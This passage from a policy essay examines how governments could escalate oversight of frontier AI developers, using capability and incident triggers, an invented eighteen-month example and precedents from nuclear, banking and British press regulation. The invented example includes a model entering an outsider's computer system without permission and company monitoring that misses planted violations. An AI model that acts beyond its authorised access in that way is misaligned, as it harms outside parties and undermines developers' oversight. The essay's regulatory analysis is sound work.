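Most trigger proposals for AI build on developers' own if-then commitments, which are promises to take a particular measure if a model reaches a capability defined in advance. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use biological or similar weapons, the developer would strengthen security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. Some commitments also involve the government. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Google DeepMind says it will share information with the appropriate authorities when a model reaches a critical capability level. A law could keep this structure but set the thresholds itself and make the response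 compulsory.

Such a law would have to deal with inconclusive tests. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. An inconclusive test would bring safeguards into force if the developer had to show that the model was below the threshold, but not if the trigger required proof that the model was dangerous. Putting the burden on the developer is better for precautions such as tighter security, where a false alarm does little harm. Officials should need stronger evidence to impose a long ban on release.

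Hastings-Woodhouse proposes three reporting triggers, originally for a government-run AI project: fixed dates, a set increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), and the appearance of any capability on a list. Under company policies in September 2025, when she wrote, OpenAI was to run new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold. If training compute doubles every six months, those intervals are 6, 12 and about 15 months, and better algorithms would shorten them. She also wants the threshold for reporting a capability to be well below the one for pausing, so that officials have time to prepare. The companies' own capability thresholds were often too vague for this. Only xAI had named the tests it would use, and it had not decided which scores would lead to which responses.

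*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from Basel III, the international bank rules written after the financial crisis. It proposes thresholds that would tighten when frontier capabilities were rising quickly and relax when progress slowed. A "Capability Surge Index" would combine the rate of progress across the leading laboratories with results from dangerous-capability tests and benchmarks of AI agents. This has some appeal because officials have less time to react during a surge. But an industry-wide index does not show which model is dangerous, so it would be more useful for deciding how often to test models than for restricting one company.

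### Moving down

A step can end on a fixed date or when the company passes a test. An expiry date, like the time limits on orders in the FRONTIER Act, makes officials look at the evidence again, but a busy agency may let a necessary restriction lapse. A test protects the public better, though a company can be stuck for years if the test is vague or the agency is slow. The two work well together, so each step should lapse on a known date unless officials make a new finding, and a company should be able to leave the step earlier by passing a test set at the start.

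The NRC moves a plant to a lower column only once inspectors are satisfied with the repair. If an indicator turns White in the second quarter and Green in the third, the plant stays in Column 2 until then. Until 2023, a finding also had to count for at least four quarters. Dropping that minimum rewards quick repairs but leaves less time to see whether they last. The agency can therefore keep some of the extra oversight for up to two years after a plant leaves Column 4. PCA similarly requires any company that controls an undercapitalised bank to guarantee the bank's recovery plan until the bank has been adequately capitalised, on average, for four consecutive quarters.

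The test score that ends a restriction on an AI developer should be well below the score that starts it. Suppose a hacking test has 100 independent tasks and a model's true success rate is 50 percent. Its score will usually fall between 40 and 60. With a single threshold at 50, repeated tests could move the developer up and down between stages several times even if the model hadn't changed.

### An illustration: eighteen months at one developer

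The developer, the events and the thresholds in this example are invented. The agency has four steps:

1. Ordinary reporting.
2. Closer supervision, with monthly reports and a verifier who has continuing access.
3. A repair order, with a plan due in 45 days and no wider internal use of new models until the repair is complete.
4. Approval before a model's release or wide internal use.

| Trigger | Who measures it | Step required | What ends it |
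|---|---|---|---|
| Broken rule: an incident report is more than 24 hours late | The agency | 2 | Six months of punctual reports |
| Incident: a model enters an outsider's system without permission | The agency, with reports from the developer and the victim | 3 | The agency confirms that the cause is fixed |
| Failure of the lighter tool: the company's monitoring misses over 20 percent of the violations that a verifier plants | The verifier | 3 | A second verifier finds that it misses under 5 percent |
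| Capability: a model completes at least 50 percent of a secret hacking test | Government testers | 4 | With safeguards on, the testers complete under 10 percent; the developer then moves to step 2 |

The developer is always on the highest step that any open trigger requires. Every step above the first lapses after 12 months unless the agency makes a new finding. The last column of the next table shows what would happen if the agency could escalate only for misconduct.

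| Month | Event | Step with all four triggers | Step if only misconduct counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | An incident report arrives seven days late | Up to 2 | Up to 2 |
| 6 | The monitoring misses 15 of 50 planted violations | Up to 3 | Stays at 2 |
| 8 | Six months of punctual reports | Stays at 3 | Down to 1 |
| 10 | A new model completes 62 of 100 hacking tasks; the previous one completed 24 | Up to 4 | Stays at 1 |
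| 15 | Repair complete: the monitoring misses 2 of 50, and testers complete 6 of 100 tasks with safeguards on | Down to 2 | Stays at 1 |
| 18 | Nothing new | Stays at 2 | Stays at 1 |

The late report matters mainly because it brings in the verifier, who finds the weak monitoring in month 6. By then reporting has failed, because a company cannot report violations it does not see. In month 15 the developer passes both tests and moves down two steps. It does not return to step 1, because a thief who stole the weights could still use the model without its safeguards. Step 2 lapses in month 27 unless the agency makes a new finding.

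### If only misconduct counted

If escalation depended on misconduct, only the first move would still happen. The developer monitored badly, but it did monitor, as its framework promised, so the agency could not order a repair when the verifier found the same fault in month 6. The verifier would leave in month 8, two months before the jump in hacking ability. The developer could then release the new model in month 11 with monitoring that still missed about 30 percent of violations.

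If the developer had instead promised to monitor everything and secretly switched off part of the system, that would be misconduct. It would go to step 3 in month 6 under either rule and come back down once it completed the repair. But the agency still could not require approval for the new model, because getting better at hacking doesn't break any rule.

The wider set of triggers can delay a release unnecessarily. If the developer had planned to release the model in month 11 and expected sales of $150 million a month, waiting until month 15 would cost it $600 million in sales. If the hacking test exaggerated the danger, the developer would lose that money for nothing, and people defending computer systems would wait four months for a useful tool. The agency could reduce the damage by letting vetted defenders use the model from month 11 and having a second team repeat the test immediately.

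A misconduct rule also gives officials less room for abuse, since a company can avoid triggering it by keeping its promises. A secret test requires more trust in the people who run it, so the agency should apply the capability trigger to every developer in the same way. A competitor with no record of misconduct whose model scored 55 would also need approval, and neither company should be fined for its score.

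## Is a trial period needed before escalation?

Fixed triggers don't settle whether a government must give a lighter tool a set time to work before using a heavier one. People who disagree about this are often thinking of different stages. Some want a trial before Congress passes a strong law, while others want one only before officials use such a law. Governments can choose from four main rules.

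| Rule | When the strong power becomes law | When officials can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial first | Only after a lighter tool has failed | After that failure |
| Light start | When lawmakers think they need it | At once, if the danger seems serious enough to skip the lighter tools |
| Backstop | Now | Only when a trigger written into the law occurs |
| Strong tool at once | Now | Now, for every developer the law covers |

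Officials can use an existing power within a day, but a new law can take years. If the law granting a stronger power is already in place, a trial period delays the use of that power by the length of the trial. If the legislature waits for the trial to end before acting, the delay also includes the time it takes to pass the law.

### The enforcement pyramid

The case for trying lighter tools first owes most to Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to settle an old dispute between people who think companies obey only under threat of punishment and people who think persuasion works. They proposed an enforcement pyramid, in which an inspector starts at the wide base, with persuasion. If the company does not respond, she sends a warning letter, then seeks a fine, then a criminal prosecution. After that she suspends its licence, and finally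 she revokes it. When the company reforms, she moves back down the pyramid.

A second pyramid applies to whole industries. Its base is self-regulation, and the next layer is enforced self-regulation, in which companies write their own rules and the state enforces them. The third layer is ordinary regulation with punishment at officials' discretion, and the top is regulation with automatic punishment. The White House Accord belongs at the base. SB 53 is one layer up, because it lets developers write their own safety frameworks and fines large developers that break theirs.

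The reasoning comes partly from game theory. In a game that two players repeat many times, a good strategy is often "tit for tat", which means cooperating until the other side cheats, punishing it immediately, and forgiving it as soon as it cooperates again. Braithwaite's interviews with executives and inspectors in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes supported the same approach for a different reason. Most managers wanted both to make money and to obey the law. Inspectors who punished from the start lost the goodwill of companies that were willing to comply, but those who only persuaded encouraged other companies to cheat.

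Ayres and Braithwaite argue that companies cooperate at the base of the pyramid because they can see the sanctions that come later, and that removing the severe ones makes self-regulation less likely to work. But a severe sanction is not enough by itself. Television stations know that a regulator whose only power is to take them off the air will hardly ever dare to use it.

The evidence for this part of the theory is suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian regulators found that one group had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or halting oil production, but almost never used them. This fits the theory, but the data could not show whether these regulators achieved more than the others. *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite's own summary of the theory, lists later studies that support it, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime.

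The pyramid supports a trial period before officials use a strong power, but only if that power already exists, so it is not an argument for delaying legislation. American frontier developers face no federal licensing law or emergency statute. The federal government has something like the television regulator's problem. It can take a product off the market with an export-control letter, but it has very little between that and a polite request.

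### What officials gain by starting light

A trial lets officials learn before they set firm rules. METR's reviews of Anthropic showed which internal records an examiner needs to see; legislators writing a law a year earlier would have had to guess. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, Braithwaite recommends relying heavily on persuasion where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to stay current, and frontier AI fits that description better than most industries.

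In its June framework, Anthropic similarly suggests that policymakers could begin with lighter enforcement and revisit the choice as models become more capable and independent evaluators gain experience. Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside evaluation and penalties for false statements would apply from early on, and only the power to block a model might come later. Anthropic also warns that waiting for perfect policy means having none during a critical period.

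Starting with a mild measure is also fairer, because a company that would have fixed a fault after a warning letter should not have its product suspended for a month. It also helps the government in court. American judges who review limits on speech often ask whether a less restrictive measure would have worked, and a government that had already tried one could use its records to show what happened.

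Requiring a trial period can also protect companies from officials with a grudge, who would find it harder to punish a critic if they first had to show that a milder measure had failed. However, a law can provide much of this protection without a trial period. Before the Pentagon can exclude a supplier under section 3252, the procurement law it used against Anthropic, it must determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Officials therefore have to consider those measures and defend their reasons for rejecting them, but they do not have to try them first.

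### When waiting costs too much

Step-by-step escalation makes little sense if the first failure could be a catastrophe. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) argues that regulators of potentially catastrophic risks may need to go straight to the higher levels of the pyramid. But *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* (Braithwaite, 2005) favors starting with dialogue unless there are compelling reasons not to, even when a nuclear operator's safety breach puts thousands of lives at risk.

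These positions differ less than they seem to. A nuclear plant needs a licence before it opens, and its regulator can shut it down if talks with the operator fail. Braithwaite's example is therefore a good argument for talking to a licensed operator about a fault, but not for letting an operator run a plant without a licence on a trial basis.

Whether a trial period is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the possible harm. Suppose a strong tool would cost developers $100 million a month more than a light one, so a six-month trial of the light tool saves them $600 million. If the worst likely accident would cost $1 billion, the trial is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of that accident by more than 60 percentage points. If the accident would cost $100 billion, an increase of just 0.6 points would cancel the saving. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe that precisely,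 which is a good reason not to base a long trial on such an estimate.

Tit for tat also depends on there being another round. Suppose a developer gains $500 million by skipping a promised test and launching early, and officials respond with restrictions that cost it $100 million a month. Cheating loses money once the restrictions last more than five months. But the threat is a much weaker deterrent to a developer that expects the early launch to put it permanently ahead. Baldwin and Black point out that competition often influences companies far more than regulators do, and frontier developers are in an unusually intense race.

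Some companies will fail a trial because they do not know how to pass it. Braithwaite gives the example of a nuclear manager who lacks the engineering knowledge for the job. Neither persuasion nor fines will help, so the regulator has to remove him. Loss of control over AI may be a harder version of this problem, because there is still no agreed way to measure it. Giving a willing company six more months would reveal little, since nobody can yet prove that the risk is under control.

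Companies also get harder to regulate while governments wait. According to an essay in Common Dreams, Anthropic had committed to spend at least $518 billion on computing over ten years, and about 80 percent of that was non-cancellable, so the company must pay more than $400 billion even if a regulator makes it slow down. The essay adds that once pension funds and index funds hold the shares, millions of households will have a reason to oppose any pause.

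### The newspapers' last chance

Britain ran a trial of this kind on its newspapers. In 1989, after complaints about invasions of privacy, the government appointed a committee under the lawyer David Calcutt. It reported in June 1990, a few months after journalists got into the hospital bedroom of the actor Gorden Kaye. The home secretary, David Waddington, gave the newspapers 12 months to set up an independent complaints commission and promised to review it after 18 months of operation. He called this "positively the last chance" for the industry to regulate itself (Hansard, 1990).

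Waddington also said that if individual newspapers defied the commission, it would get statutory powers. If the industry failed to set up the commission, or the system broke down, Parliament would create a tribunal, led by a judge, that could award compensation and stop publication. One MP, Joseph Ashton, predicted that the tabloids would laugh at a code without sanctions.

The Press Complaints Commission opened on 1 January 1991. When the 18-month trial ended, the government asked Calcutt himself to judge the results (Hansard, 1992). His *Review of Press Self-Regulation* (1993) concluded that the commission was not an effective regulator. The industry had set it up, paid for it, dominated it and written its code. Steven Barnett makes a similar complaint on an LSE blog, writing that newspapers claimed to follow Calcutt's plan while quietly dropping the parts they disliked.

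Calcutt's committee had set two triggers for a statutory tribunal. The first was the industry's failure to carry out all the committee's recommendations within 12 months, and Calcutt found that this had happened in substance. The second was a serious breakdown of the system, such as large-scale and deliberate flouting of the code. Several cases worried him, including two newspapers' contempt for the commission, but he did not think they amounted to a breakdown. He then wrote that "it is not the triggers that matter" and relied on his overall assessment.

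Calcutt had designed the test and also judged the results, but he then based his decision on other grounds. That made it easier to dismiss his verdict as one lawyer's opinion. He accepted that there was force in the argument that two years was too short, but he listed twelve changes the system would need and did not believe the industry would make them. The Independent reported that a meeting of 21 editors and senior staff from the national newspapers rejected his tribunal and endorsed changes of their own.

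The government took until July 1995 to give its full answer. Virginia Bottomley, the minister then responsible, rejected the tribunal and told MPs that self-regulation "still has a case to prove", according to Hansard (1995). She also declined to create new offences against bugging and trespass by reporters because they were too hard to draft, although the government had accepted them in principle five years earlier. The Independent reported that the Labour peer Lord Donoughue, a former assistant editor of the Times, accused the home secretary of vetoing the offences for fear of offending the press before an election.

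That accusation came from a political opponent, and ministers also had better reasons to oppose the tribunal. A parliamentary committee had opposed it too, and a state body that can stop newspapers from publishing is a serious threat to free speech. The trial also brought some change, since by 1995 most of the commission's members came from outside the press. Calcutt's history of earlier reforms describes a similar case, in which newspapers agreed to a voluntary press council in 1953 only after an MP had introduced a bill to create one by law.

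So the threat of legislation produced some reform, but Parliament did not legislate when the trial failed. It had passed nothing in 1990 that would take effect if the commission failed, so Calcutt's verdict started a new political argument, in which the industry on trial had great influence over the ministers who had to decide. Parliament could have passed the tribunal law in 1990 with a start date of 1993, and the newspapers would then have needed another vote to stop it.

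### Waiting for savings banks to recover

American regulators gave failing savings and loan associations, or thrifts, much more time in the 1980s. Thrifts took deposits and lent mostly to home buyers. When interest rates rose, they had to pay depositors more while their old mortgages still earned low rates, and many became insolvent. Regulators often let them stay open, hoping they would recover, a policy called forbearance.

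The FDIC's *History of the Eighties* reports that the number of insolvent thrifts rose from 43 in 1980 to 415 in 1982 and 705 in 1985. Of 237 thrifts that were insolvent in 1982 by ordinary accounting rules, 68 had regained solvency by 1987. But based on the book's figures, the estimated cost of failures rose from about 10 percent of the failed thrifts' assets in 1981 to 33 percent in 1985 and 48 percent in 1988.

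The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1991 that failing to close thrifts as soon as they became insolvent had cost $66 billion, more than half of a $127 billion bailout, according to American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says*. Allowing for the thrifts that might survive reduced the estimate by only $1.5 billion, according to American Banker's *Budget office took pains in estimating bailout*.

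Other studies also find that delay raised costs, though by different amounts. *Capital forbearance and thrifts* followed 996 thrifts that did not meet capital standards at the end of the 1970s and found that delay cost over $16 billion more, in 1979 dollars, than prompt action would have. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess* covered 1985 to 1989 and found that the cost of delay rose on average, though not in every year.

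Delay raised the cost partly because the owners of an insolvent thrift had little left to lose, which gave them reason to gamble with insured deposits. An AI developer that is falling behind might likewise take more risks during a trial period, especially if it expects stricter rules at the end.

Forbearance was also a badly designed trial. It had no fixed end, and regulators relaxed the capital rules along the way, so a thrift could pass without improving its finances. Regulators also had reasons to prolong it. In 1985 the government's insurance fund had $4.6 billion in reserves, while insolvent thrifts held $358 billion in assets. Officials could not have afforded to close them all, and admitting the problem would have damaged their reputations. An AI agency without the staff to run a licensing system would have a similar reason to keep extending a trial of voluntary audits.

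The comparison is limited because a bank's losses are easier to count than the risks of an AI model, and falling property prices explain some of the later cost. But the research is good evidence that waiting can cost more than acting early, even when some of the companies recover.

### Grace periods in Europe and South Korea

The European Union and South Korea chose a milder kind of delay. They made the duties law first and held back the penalties.

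In Europe, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The powers took effect on schedule because the Act had already set the date and required no further vote. But the Commission's power to demand information was delayed too, so during that year it could not make companies explain what they were doing. It would have learned more if the Act had delayed only the fines.

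Legislators can postpone even a statutory deadline. The AI Act's separate duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU has moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. Still, postponing a legal duty takes a public decision, whereas the British government could break its promise to newspaper readers by doing nothing.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least a year. In the meantime, it would investigate companies only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. That exception is sensible, but the lack of a fixed end date is a weakness, because officials must eventually choose to become stricter and each postponement will be easy to defend. The delay has not weakened deterrence much, since the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which a developer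 with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in within half a minute.

### How long a trial can last

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.2 five months later, on 9 November. At that pace, the company would replace its model three times during an 18-month trial like the one for British newspapers. By the end, officials would be judging how well a tool had worked on models that were no longer current.

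A very short trial has the opposite problem, because officials may see too little to judge. Suppose a developer's models cause two reportable incidents a year on average, at random times. The last column below shows the chance that no incident would occur during a trial of each length. The third column assumes that training computation keeps doubling every six months.

| Length of trial | Five-month model intervals | Growth in training computation | Chance of seeing no incident |
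|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 | 2 times | 37% |
| 12 months | 2.4 | 4 times | 14% |
| 18 months | 3.6 | 8 times | 5% |
| 61 months, from Waddington's warning to Bottomley's answer | 12 | More than 1,000 times | Almost none |

A trial that counts only incidents will be either too short to be informative or too long to be safe. A verifier can instead plant violations and check whether the company's monitoring catches them, which might take a few weeks. Officials can also pool results across companies. With five similar developers, the chance of seeing no incident anywhere in six months falls below 1 percent. Pooling tests the tool across the industry, but officials would learn little about any one company.

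Six months seems a reasonable limit for most trials of voluntary or light measures on frontier models. It is long enough for two quarterly reports and a round of planted tests, and short enough that it usually covers only one new model. Officials could allow more time for something slow to build, such as a market of qualified auditors, if they can still act against a dangerous model in the meantime.

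### Who wants which rule

The White House's stated position is closest to "trial first". Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Accord relies on self-policing and created no new regulatory requirements. The administration has set deadlines for the companies' promises, but none for deciding whether self-policing has worked. In June, however, it acted much closer to "light start", going from voluntary testing to a worldwide suspension within days.

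Anthropic's framework also fits "light start", because it lets lawmakers postpone the power to block models and, for imminent catastrophic risks, suggests provisional remedies that would lapse unless a court upheld them. The draft bill Anthropic circulated in the autumn is a backstop, since it would let a judge suspend a dangerous model even if the company had not failed earlier. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act are also a backstop.

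The Common Dreams essay calls for using the strong tool at once. It asks the Congress that convenes on 3 January 2027 to pass a law within a hundred days, or by mid-April, barring frontier developers from selling shares to the public without a federal licence. Companies that are already public, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, would also need a licence for their frontier work. Anthropic has gone public since the essay appeared, so this requirement would now apply to it too. A hundred days is very little time to write a licensing system without an agreed safety test, and Congress could pass a narrow emergency power much sooner.

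Opponents of escalation do not fit any of the four rules. The R Street Institute is hostile to state ownership but accepts broad taxes and regulations that apply to everyone. It fears that officials will use any point of control to intimidate companies. This is a real objection to backstops, because even an unused power can frighten people, and the enforcement pyramid relies on that effect. The best protection is to define the trigger narrowly, so that a company that has not met it can safely refuse officials' demands.

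Of the four options, a backstop combined with a short trial of lighter tools looks best. It keeps most of the advantages of starting light and avoids the British mistake of threatening a law that did not exist. Someone who thinks today's models are already too dangerous to train should instead want the strong tool now.

### Terms for a fair trial

Suppose Congress wants to test whether voluntary outside audits work before making them compulsory. In spring 2027 it enacts a law that starts a trial on 1 May and requires audits from 1 November, except at companies that have passed. Four things would make this a fair test.

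The trial ends on 31 October, and only a new law can extend it. An agency with the power to grant extensions would probably use it, for the same reasons that thrift regulators granted them.

To pass the trial, each company has to give its auditor unredacted access, publish the auditor's main findings and fix any serious fault within 60 days. Its monitoring also has to catch at least 80 percent of the violations that a verifier plants. Officials can replace a test that has become too easy for the models, but they cannot lower the pass mark during the trial. Someone who did not design the trial should judge the results.

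On 1 November, audits automatically become compulsory for a company unless the Secretary of Commerce has published a finding, with reasons, that it passed the trial. The Secretary makes this decision, rather than the more independent Government Accountability Office, because of *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). In that case the Supreme Court struck down automatic budget cuts that depended on a report by the office's head, because Congress can remove him and he therefore cannot exercise executive power. The office could still publicly review the Secretary's finding. Congress should also fund the agency's extra staff when the trial begins, so that the agency has enough people to apply the stronger rule if a company fails the trial.

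A pass should lapse after a year, or sooner if the company builds a much more capable model, because it shows only that the company managed the models it had between May and October.

The trial period must have an emergency exception that lets officials suspend a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk before the trial ends. That power needs its own limits, including a written finding, an early expiry date and access to a judge, or officials could use it to skip the trial whenever they got impatient. The exception should apply even to a company that is passing every test, because good conduct during a trial of audits does not make a model safe.
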